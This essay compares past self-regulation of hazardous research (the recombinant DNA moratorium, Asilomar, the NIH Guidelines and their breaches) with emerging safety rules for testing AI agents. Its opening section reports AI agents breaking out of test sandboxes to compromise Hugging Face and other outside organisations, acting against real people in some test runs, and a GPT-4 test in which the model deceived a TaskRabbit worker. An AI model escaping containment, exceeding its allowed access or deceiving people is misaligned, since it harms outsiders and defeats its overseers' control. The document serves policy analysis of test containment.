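# How scientific communities have set shared rules for hazardous experiments, and what this means for testing AI agents

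## Why agent tests need shared safety rules

Shared safety rules for hazardous experiments are limits that people doing dangerous work agree to follow. They cover which experiments to avoid, what barriers to put around the others, and whom to tell when something goes wrong. Biologists wrote such rules in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, which is DNA that combines genetic material from different organisms. Companies that make DNA to order followed in the 2000s. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators of American nuclear power plants founded a body through which they inspect one another's plants. Organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) are now writing their own rules, because some of the systems they test can act on the world outside the laboratory.

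Those systems are agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot that simply answers a question, an agent works toward a goal by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. It consists of an ordinary language model and software, called a harness or scaffold, that passes the model's requests to the tools and keeps track of the work. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that the same model never completes in a simpler harness. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and its harness together.

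### How a test becomes a hazard

An evaluator is an organisation or team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Some evaluators work inside the companies that build the models, while others work outside them, including the nonprofit METR, the start-up Irregular and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2024 AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed what the institute looked for, including help with chemical, biological and computer attacks, the ability to operate in ways that might limit human oversight, and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. AISI thought the science was too young to certify any system as safe, but outside testing could still check the companies' claims and give governments some warning.

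A common exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a target computer system and set the agent to find it. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent produces the flag or uses up its budget. The trouble is that testers want to learn the most the model can do. If the model refuses to break into a computer, they learn very little about what a determined attacker could get out of it after finding a way around the refusal.

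Evaluators practise elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model does not show by default. AISI asked developers for a "helpful only" version of each model alongside the release version, the power to switch safeguards off, and the means to train the model further. More computing effort helps too. In an AISI test of hacking ability cited in OpenAI's playbook, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The playbook counts it as a failure of measurement if a weak harness or a small budget hides an ability. It also lists what a good test report should contain: the claim under test, the tasks, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. The list omits containment, which is understandable because the playbook is about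 getting valid results. But this means evaluators had a written standard that encouraged stronger tests before they had a comparable one for containing them.

Testers also remove protections to make tests realistic. Human attackers have the internet, so AISI gave agents internet access in its hacking tests. It also turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such settings as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". Each setting makes the result more informative but removes a protection that shields the public from the released version of the same model.

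*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already listed harm during testing among the hazards of evaluating models. Its example was an early test of GPT-4, in which evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The paper warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet could end with the model doing so. It also likened some deliberate training of dangerous models to "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities to study them. It briefly advised evaluators to establish safety protocols where necessary.

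In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the same month, AISI found agents acting against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

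### Containment, and why one careful tester is not enough

Containment means the physical, biological or technical barriers that keep an experiment from affecting the outside world. In biology it may be a sealed cabinet, or a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For agents it is mainly a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes one arrangement, in which the testing software stays outside the sandbox and sends the agent's commands in, so any damage they cause happens inside it. AISI grades isolation on three measures: which tools the agent may use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the agent can reach over a network. More capable models are harder to test safely, because nobody can say beforehand which tools a capable agent will need for a long task or how well it will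 use them.

Containment differs from scope, which evaluators define as the systems a test permits an agent to touch and the actions it permits the agent to take. An agent with permission to browse the web can deceive a stranger without breaking through any barrier. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written by the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines "control incident" broadly enough to include such cases. The term covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits an operator has set, whether or not they affect an outsider.

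Each evaluator should write good rules for itself, but this is not enough. One reason is that no single organisation controls a test. The developer supplies the model and decides which filters to remove, while a contractor may build the environment. A misconfiguration at one contractor can then expose every developer that uses it, as well as outsiders whose systems the agent reaches and who never agreed to the test.

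Sandboxes, monitoring and staff to watch the runs take money and time, and evaluators are often short of time because a release is imminent, as AISI noted in 2024. A team that skips these precautions finishes sooner and may report a higher score, since its agents had more room to work. It also benefits from any trust that careful teams have earned for the field. Economists call such a team a free rider because it gains from others' compliance while avoiding the burden of complying itself. How tempting this is depends on how much money and time the precautions take and on the consequences of skipping them, both of which can change.

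Evaluators could agree on common safety rules and still let the barriers vary from test to test. A written chemistry exam doesn't need a sealed network, and a sandbox strict enough for the worst case would ruin many useful experiments. AISI's own toolkit leaves the level of isolation to technical leads and the senior people responsible, who decide case by case. Shared rules could set out who makes that decision, what that person has to consider and what goes on record.

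Self-regulation is when the people or firms doing risky work write rules and apply them to themselves. The advantage is that they understand the work best, and the weakness is that they also want to get on with it. How well this works may depend largely on whether the private rules have state backing, meaning a government's power to fund, license, punish or take over. State backing differs from state authorship. For example, three arms of the US government wrote the *Key Practices*, but all ten practices are voluntary.

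### Adopted, lasting, enforced

People who say a safety rule "worked" may mean that everyone signed it, that it still exists decades later, or that violators got caught. Each of these needs separate evidence, since a rule can do well on one and badly on the others.

Adoption depends on who has accepted a rule and what the rule covers. Assessing it means comparing the signatories with everyone who does the work, and checking the rule's clauses on scope. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Ten members is wide adoption by this field's standards, but the guidance places tests of agents outside its scope. It notes that many of its practices still apply to those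 tests, and refers readers to other documents on matters such as how to configure a sandbox. Every evaluator could therefore adopt the guidance without adopting a rule for agent tests, which are the most likely to have effects outside the test environment.

A durable rule is one that people still follow, in original or revised form, after the people and the alarm that produced it are gone. A rule that stays fixed while the hazard grows gives less protection, even if nobody breaks it. AISI, for example, has said that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A rule shows signs of durability when a named body has the job and the budget to revise it, when that body has made a revision that people followed, and when the rule has outlasted its founders. No rule for agent tests can meet that last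 condition yet. The *Key Practices* date from October 2026 and are in version 1.0, though they anticipate that new technical solutions will reshape the details.

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a class of experiments. Moratoriums are usually temporary, so one that ended should not be counted as a rule that failed to last. It should be judged by what replaced it.

I consider a rule enforced if someone will probably notice a breach and the violator will lose something as a result.

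The signs are an inspector, someone the inspector reports to, and a penalty. The penalty need not be a fine, since losing a grant, a licence, a customer or access to a model may hurt more. A clean record proves little without an inspector, because the number of known breaches depends on how hard anyone has looked. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own past test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet.

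A promise from the same autumn shows how small the penalty for a breach can be. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and in November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and granted that they plausibly met a separate commitment to the White House, but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge. If that reading is right, an observer noticed the breach, and the visible penalty was a critical article.

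### Two things to agree on

Evaluators might coordinate on how to run dangerous tests safely, or on the terms on which companies give them access. People who discuss "standards for evaluators" tend to conflate the two. Altman's pledge did not concern sandboxes, which are part of running tests safely.

The *Key Practices* address safe testing and cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The people at risk are outsiders whom an agent might reach. Evaluators can regulate themselves by adopting most such rules immediately, without anyone else's permission.

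Terms of access have to be negotiated with the AI companies, chiefly for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company admits them because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so it lets outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions. Those reports could mislead if the evaluators saw too little or had reason to favor the company. To guard against this, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands that companies not own the evaluators, that payment not depend on the findings, that each company have several evaluators, and that methods and access be disclosed. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, one of the evaluators,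 adds that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

An evaluator's independence does not determine how carefully it runs a test. Safety matters more as evaluators gain deeper access, because they may then be handling more capable models with fewer safeguards.

### Why biology, DNA suppliers and nuclear power

Rules for testing AI agents are too new to show what makes such rules last, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Biology, DNA synthesis and nuclear power are useful because in each field, work inside a building could harm people outside it, practitioners wrote at least some of the rules themselves, and enough has happened since to compare what people promised with what they did. These fields are also worth comparing because their outcomes differ.

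The biologists limited their own experiments, first with recombinant DNA and later with transmissible influenza and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Researchers compete to publish first, and many depend on public grants, which gives the government leverage over them. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health, a major funder of the work, used that leverage when it issued the NIH Guidelines in 1976.

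DNA synthesis companies sell material that others might misuse, but do not perform the dangerous experiments themselves. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) agree to screen orders and customers, but they compete with firms outside the consortium, and a customer refused by one company can try another.

Nuclear plant operators, by contrast, own a small number of expensive, immovable plants and cannot run them without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), works alongside the NRC, which can shut a plant down.

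AI testing resembles each of these in part. An evaluator planning a hacking test is in the biologist's position, while a developer that hands over a model with its filters off is closer to the DNA supplier. Embedded evaluators are usually compared to the NRC's resident inspectors, who work full-time at nuclear plants. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes the comparison and asks who funds the evaluators, pointing to ties with the industry and with a small circle of charities. Embedded evaluators also get access because the company has agreed to it, whereas resident inspectors are federal employees backed by a licensing agency.

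We can't estimate from these cases how often self-regulation succeeds, because they are few and famous, and rules that failed quietly leave little record. The cases can show how self-regulation works, including who noticed a breach, what the consequences were, and who rewrote the rule when the science changed. Recombinant DNA is the earliest case, and it is unusual because the scientists called a halt before anyone was known to have been harmed.

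## How biologists paused and then regulated recombinant DNA work, 1973–1976

A recombinant DNA experiment moves a piece of DNA into an organism that would probably never have received it in nature. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the usual steps. The experimenter starts with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome. The experimenter cuts it open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular places, and cuts the foreign DNA the same way. The foreign DNA can come from any living species. The cut pieces have "sticky" ends that pair up, and another enzyme seals the joins. The experimenter then puts the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA along with its own. Biologists call the plasmid the vector and the bacterium the host.

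The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which biologists knew well and could grow cheaply, but strains of *E. coli* also live in the human gut.

### The experiment that Berg put off

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working on ways to join bacterial DNA to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz told a summer course about a plan to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg, alarmed that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. According to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg at first thought the call outrageous. But after asking colleagues, he could not convince himself that the experiment was free of risk, or that he was entitled to take the risk on behalf of the people around him. By the end of the year he had postponed the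 experiment.

The little evidence available was reassuring. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and participants at a meeting Berg organised in January 1973 found no sign of extra cancer among the several million recipients. This did not show what SV40 genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

Meanwhile the technique was getting easier, so one laboratory could no longer control the hazard by postponing its own work. Mertz had found a way to join DNA with two enzymes instead of six, which she thought a bright high-school student could use. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California then joined two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and grew the result in *E. coli*.

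### From the Gordon Conference to the Berg letter

Boyer described these results in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a week-long meeting of specialists in New Hampshire. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health from 1975 to 1981 and issued its rules, so he had a stake in the story. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the dangers. On the last morning, the remaining attendees talked for about half an hour. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem and to publish their request, which *Science* printed that September.

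The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues for a day in April 1974. In July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 experiments would give antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins to bacterial strains that had neither. Type 2 experiments would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signers also urged colleagues to weigh work with ordinary animal DNA carefully, because such DNA often contains sequences also found in tumour viruses, but they did not ask for a halt to it.

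They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile science would suffer. The pause was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. In the meantime, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to appoint a committee to study the risks and draft guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

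Some of the eleven signers had a lot to lose. When Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had been at the April meeting, he threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign, and later invited Boyer. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, did not want the appeal to look like a private letter, so the group became an official Academy committee before publishing the appeal.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Some evidence does support the claim, though. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged in writing to stop Type 1 experiments he had already begun, and the French research agency applied the moratorium when it reviewed grants that summer.

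Researchers kept to the Berg letter more reliably than to an earlier promise. From about 1972, NIH asked outside scientists to sign an agreement on precautions before it sent them certain hybrid viruses, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke it. The Berg letter was easier to obey because it covered two narrow kinds of work, the pause turned out to last seven months, and rivals were pausing too.

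### Asilomar: agreeing without data

The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Dworkin, one of four lawyers who attended, counted 82 American and 52 foreign scientists besides the organisers, and 16 journalists (*Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, 1978). Berg made the final decision on which scientists to invite. The journalists agreed not to file stories until the meeting was over.

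Three working groups brought proposals that differed widely. The plasmid group wrote a long, restrictive scheme. The virus group wrote two pages, and all but one of its members agreed that existing precautions for moderate-risk tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. The dissenter, Andrew Lewis, wanted to wait for safer vectors. The third group, on DNA from animals and other complex organisms, put every "shotgun" experiment in its highest hazard class. In a shotgun experiment, the researcher cuts up an organism's whole DNA and inserts the fragments without knowing what they contain.

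No one could settle these differences with data. The experiments that might have measured the hazard were among those the groups wanted to restrict, and the experts in gene splicing knew little about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They had to admit that they had little experience with them.

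The most helpful proposal was to make the bacteria themselves safer. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on building hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside a laboratory. By the next morning, a group of virus specialists had designed a safer vector on paper. The idea was attractive because a wrong guess about the gene inside a bacterium matters much less if the bacterium dies soon after it escapes. It also gave researchers a way to resume their experiments, and it required skills they already had.

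The conference organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), proposed in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels, from ordinary good practice, such as lab coats and no eating at the bench, to laboratories with air locks, showers and treated exhaust air. Protection would start out strict and change as knowledge improved. Scientists who disagreed about how dangerous the work was could all accept this, because they only had to agree on which experiments were riskier and how strict to be at first, not on how likely harm was.

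### The lawyers' evening and the vote

Apart from a short talk on Monday, the programme did not cover law and public policy until Wednesday night. Dworkin recalls that when people raised legal or policy questions earlier, the chairs ignored them or ruled them out of order.

Dworkin, speaking on liability, told the scientists that courts might hold them responsible if their work injured someone, and that federal regulators of workplace safety might take an interest. Lawyers would have found this elementary, but it frightened the audience. No government had yet imposed rules on the work, and he suggested that if the scientists wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them, they should regulate themselves too strictly rather than too loosely. Several of the drafters told him the next day that the session had strongly affected the statement. This is Dworkin's account of his own influence, but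 Fredrickson similarly concludes that the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to close ranks and finish what they had begun.

The organisers drafted for most of the night and handed out the statement at 8:30 on Thursday morning, and the meeting had to end by noon. Brenner polled the room on whether work should resume with safeguards, and nearly everyone agreed that it should, but they disputed the details. Participants shouted amendments too fast for others to write down, and one protested that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's text. Cohen objected that he could not support wording he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against in the final show of hands, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the Berg letter. Anderson later explained that he had voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

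Dworkin likened the proceedings to a colonial New England town meeting, in which the leading citizens proposed and the townspeople ratified. The comparison seems fair. The near-unanimous vote is good evidence that biologists wanted to resume work under some precautions, but weaker evidence that they had agreed on the specific ones in the text.

### What the NIH Guidelines required

The new advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Writing the permanent rules took sixteen months. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reports that a July 1975 draft drew many critical letters, most calling it too lax. The committee went through three versions line by line that December, and in February 1976 NIH discussed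 the result at an open meeting with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment.

Fredrickson issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They bound NIH's own laboratories and anyone who held its grants or contracts, and the agency hoped others would follow them voluntarily. In its announcement, the National Institutes of Health (1976) noted that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

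The Guidelines combined two kinds of containment. The first, physical containment, had four levels. P1 required standard microbiological practice. P2 and P3 added progressively stricter procedures and equipment, including safety cabinets and rooms kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building. P4 required an isolated facility built for maximum containment.

Biological containment had three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 combined the common laboratory strain K12, which does not usually establish itself in a healthy bowel, with a vector unlikely to spread. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the host or the vector genetically and prove in laboratory tests that the combination would hardly ever survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required further proof from tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Every permitted *E. coli* experiment needed both a P level and an EK level, so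 that if one barrier failed, the other could make up for it.

The rules banned some experiments at any level of containment because a failure could do too much damage. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or tumour viruses, clone genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, make plant diseases more severe, or deliberately release any recombinant organism. They also could not give microbes drug resistance that those microbes do not acquire naturally if this might make a treatment less effective. Work with DNA known to make harmful products had to stay under ten litres, unless the committee granted an exception for an experiment of direct benefit to society.

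For shotgun experiments in *E. coli*, the required containment depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. These are some of the combinations that Singer lists:

| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates (adult tissue) | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates (adult tissue, no potent toxin) | P2 with EK2 |
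| Plants (no known disease or toxin) | P2 with EK1 |
| Bacteria of the lowest hazard class that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

Suppose a biologist in 1976 wanted to find one gene in the DNA of a chicken. The experiment was not on the forbidden list. It counted as a shotgun experiment because it involved cutting up all of the chicken's DNA, and the entry for birds required P3 and EK2, meaning a low-pressure laboratory and a weakened strain that NIH had certified. The grant application had to include an estimate of the hazard and a certificate that suitable facilities existed, and NIH's scientific reviewers would check both.

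Biologists could qualify for less strict containment in two ways. One was to first purify the gene until it made up at least 99% of the DNA by weight, and show that no harmful genes were present. This lowered the requirement by one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. The other was to do the shotgun experiment at P3 and EK2, pick out the bacteria that carried the right fragment, and show that the fragment was harmless. Biologists could then continue working with those bacteria at P2 and EK1.

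The same experiment with a monkey instead of a chicken required either a P4 laboratory and an EK2 system or a P3 laboratory and an EK3 system. As of January 1977, no one had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do the work. The organisers at Asilomar had asked for the second-highest level of laboratory in such cases.

The ranking was based on plausible guesses. Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes might work in humans and because primate tissue might carry viruses that infect people. Whatever its flaws, the table gave applicants and reviewers the same starting answer, which a case-by-case approach like AISI's cannot guarantee.

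The National Institutes of Health admitted that confidence in the Guidelines rested essentially on scientists' judgement, but it did offer one calculation. If bacteria with foreign DNA made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than their natural rivals, they would fall to one in a million after 207 generations, or between eight and nine days at one generation an hour. This assumes that the foreign DNA slows the bacteria's growth. A gene for antibiotic resistance can instead be an advantage wherever the drug is in use, which helps to explain why the Berg letter had singled out such genes.

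### Who decided what counted as a risk

Objections to the scientists' role began during the conference. On the Wednesday the organisers distributed an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, several of them bacterial geneticists or molecular biologists. The writers did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter at the conference.

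In *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, scholars of science and society, argue that the scientists at Asilomar reduced the question to the hazard they understood best, an accidental escape from a laboratory, and so obliged everyone else to defer to them. The organisers had kept biological weapons and ethics off the agenda. The essay quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Jasanoff and her colleagues think the bitter disputes over genetically modified crops later reopened questions that Asilomar had excluded. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's legacy is the model of self-regulation it established rather than its specific rules.

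Good evidence supports much of this. Dworkin heard participants say repeatedly that it was crucial to avoid outside control, and he watched the chairs put off questions about policy. The essay goes too far in claiming that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never came up. In their summary statement, Berg and colleagues warned of serious problems if industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale, and they deferred experiments above ten litres that might make harmful products. The outcome is also hard to describe as a simple escape from control, since the signers of the Berg letter had themselves asked NIH to write guidelines, and NIH wrote stricter ones than the conference had. But NIH was also the main funder of the research, and its rules addressed only the problem the biologists had framed, which was how to stop organisms getting out.

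Berg defended the narrow agenda. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that he thought the meeting succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Even Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy who listed the conference's failings, conceded that a more open process might have lost control of the issues. The organisers could also point out that they had invited the press and, apparently, at least one prominent critic, the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith. Dworkin found their procedure "incredible" but did not think it immoral, because they had interrupted their own research and exposed it to public scrutiny when they could have kept quiet. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served on NIH's advisory committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that caution was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975. He grants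 that the invitation list was narrow, but sees a more serious fault in the 1976 Guidelines, which had no clear procedure for timely revision.

Berg's defence of the narrow agenda is persuasive given the work the meeting did. In three and a half days, biologists could rank experiments by risk and describe the laboratories needed for them, but they could hardly have settled the ethics of genetic engineering as well. However, the agreement carried no authority on the questions the meeting left out.

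Many of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000. Participants concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology because opinion was too polarised for consensus, containment did not answer the public's commercial and ethical worries, and too many of the scientists had money at stake. A larger gathering, "The Spirit of Asilomar", marked the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy organised it with support from the Science History Institute. Its subject, the futures of biotechnology, was much broader than whether to resume a few classes of experiment. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 300 people from six continents attended the four-day meeting at the same conference centre.

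## How the recombinant DNA rules were enforced and revised after 1976

Compliance with the NIH Guidelines was a condition of NIH grants, and the agency could suspend or end the grant of a scientist who broke them. The Guidelines were not a law, and scientists who ignored them did not risk a fine or prosecution. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters counts the funding condition among the reasons the arrangement worked, because most of the money for such research in the 1970s was federal. Sweetnam (1976), in *DNA for Love of Money*, reported that Harvard Medical School set up an oversight committee that December to protect its federal grants, which made up more than half of its budget.

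### Who checked the work

Before starting an experiment, a scientist signed a Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement, promising to follow the Guidelines, and the university forwarded it to NIH. The university's biosafety committee decided whether the laboratory was suitable for it. The national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which had first met the day after Asilomar, proposed changes to the rules and assessed new combinations of bacteria and plasmids, but only the NIH director could certify a combination for use.

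RAC met in public and published its papers. Most of its early members were scientists, but in late 1978 the director enlarged it to include a wider range of views. It met about four times a year, while laboratories were competing daily to clone genes. According to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 for a US bioethics commission, the NIH office that handled the paperwork described itself as "desperately understaffed". NIH had no inspectors of its own and relied on the local committees, whose members were often judging colleagues from the same institution.

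The grant condition did not apply to companies that paid for their own research. Cook-Deegan reports that companies followed the Guidelines anyway, and by 1980 firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily sending RAC their plans for large-scale production. One reason was that Congress was considering laws that might have been more burdensome, and another was that other agencies had powers NIH lacked. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators compelled compliance. A company that hoped to sell a drug would eventually need the FDA's approval.

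In return, the companies wanted secrecy and a quick route to market. RAC members had to decide, for the first time, whether to close their meetings to protect trade secrets. Fredrickson urged them to take on the work until the FDA could do it, and later believed they had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. But the committee gave up some of the openness that had made it credible. Companies also had no NIH grants to lose and faced no inspections, so they had little reason to report a breach.

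### The known breaches

In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was trying to clone the rat insulin gene. A colleague telephoned to say that RAC had approved pBR322, a new plasmid that made cloning much easier. Ullrich had been in the country for six months and apparently did not know that the approval was provisional, or that nobody could use the plasmid until the director certified it. The group learned this on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria it had already made, and by early March it had cloned the gene.

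The department chairman, William Rutter, then spoke to NIH's deputy director by telephone, and they decided against a formal disclosure. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with another plasmid, pMB9, after NIH certified it in April. The head of UCSF's biosafety committee heard rumours of the breach from a technician in May. NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently learned of it only in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called to ask. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) noted that scientists were questioning how UCSF had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer with similar experiments.

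Wade's article led to a Senate hearing, but the university and NIH investigations ended with no further action. The most serious consequence came 18 years later in a patent dispute with Eli Lilly. In December 1995 a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly gone on using pBR322, kept DNA from the forbidden experiment, and attributed the resulting data to pMB9 in their patent application. The judge ruled the patent unenforceable. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1997 because the choice of plasmid would not have mattered to a patent examiner, but it held the disputed claims invalid for other reasons.

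Nobody was in danger, since tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available. NIH certified it in July. The rules had therefore forbidden a safer plasmid for several months while permitting less safe ones. Delays like this give scientists a reason to treat the rules as a formality.

The case of Charles Thomas at Harvard Medical School was about paperwork. Thomas had sat on the committee that wrote the Guidelines and openly called the dangers "imaginary". *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist* (Hays) traces the affair to a graduate student who reported that Thomas was doing P3 experiments in a P2 laboratory. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, then requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and NIH found that it had no signed agreement from Thomas. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor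 Who Filed Late Form* (Dahl, 1977) reported that Thomas had given Harvard the form on 2 November, but that NIH did not receive it until 9 December, more than three weeks after the deadline.

NIH barred Thomas from using a $112,000 grant for recombinant DNA work, though not for other research. It lifted the bar in June 1978, after investigators found no evidence of unsafe practice. Thomas did admit that he had "misspoken" to Harvard's biosafety committee, which Cook-Deegan considers a transparent attempt to hurry its approval of the laboratory. NIH had imposed the restriction within about a week of discovering that a form was missing, whereas nobody lost a grant over the actual breach at UCSF. A missing form is easy to prove, and by December the Senate and the press were watching the agency.

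In August 1980, Samuel Ian Kennedy of the University of California, San Diego, acknowledged that he had accidentally cloned a virus that the rules did not allow (*The Wrong Virus*, Science News, August 1980). It is unclear who first noticed. According to the Associated Press' *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended*, the university suspended Kennedy for one day, changed the locks and posted guards after someone stole a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from the laboratory. The chancellor lifted the suspension "once the lab was secure", so the suspension looks more like a response to the theft than a penalty for the cloning.

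Martin Cline deliberately broke the rules while treating patients. Cline headed the haematology department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by inserting a working gene into patients' bone marrow cells. Two UCLA committees, one for research on people and one for biosafety, had a claim to review the plan, but at first each deferred to the other. Cline avoided the biosafety committee by promising to cut up the DNA before use so that it would no longer count as recombinant. All four outside experts who reviewed the plan thought it premature. In July 1980, before UCLA had ruled, Cline treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy, using recombinant DNA after telling both that he would not. UCLA rejected the plan the day after the Italian treatment ended.

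Rumours among blood researchers reached W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist. An NIH ethicist telephoned Cline, who denied everything. NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as department chairman, NIH ended several of his grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation mattered most and was a fitting penalty for someone who may have been seeking fame. However, Cline's more serious offence was breaking the rules protecting human subjects, so the case is weaker evidence of how NIH would have punished a breach of the recombinant DNA rules alone.

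The UCSF, Thomas and Cline cases came to light because people talked and a reporter, a campaign group or a scientist at NIH followed it up, not through routine checks. Rivalry and the Freedom of Information Act also helped expose them. The threat to funding was real once a case became public, but it is hard to know how many breaches went unnoticed. Cook-Deegan, who had access to NIH's files on Cline, refers to only two known violations and leaves out Kennedy's.

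### Cambridge and Congress

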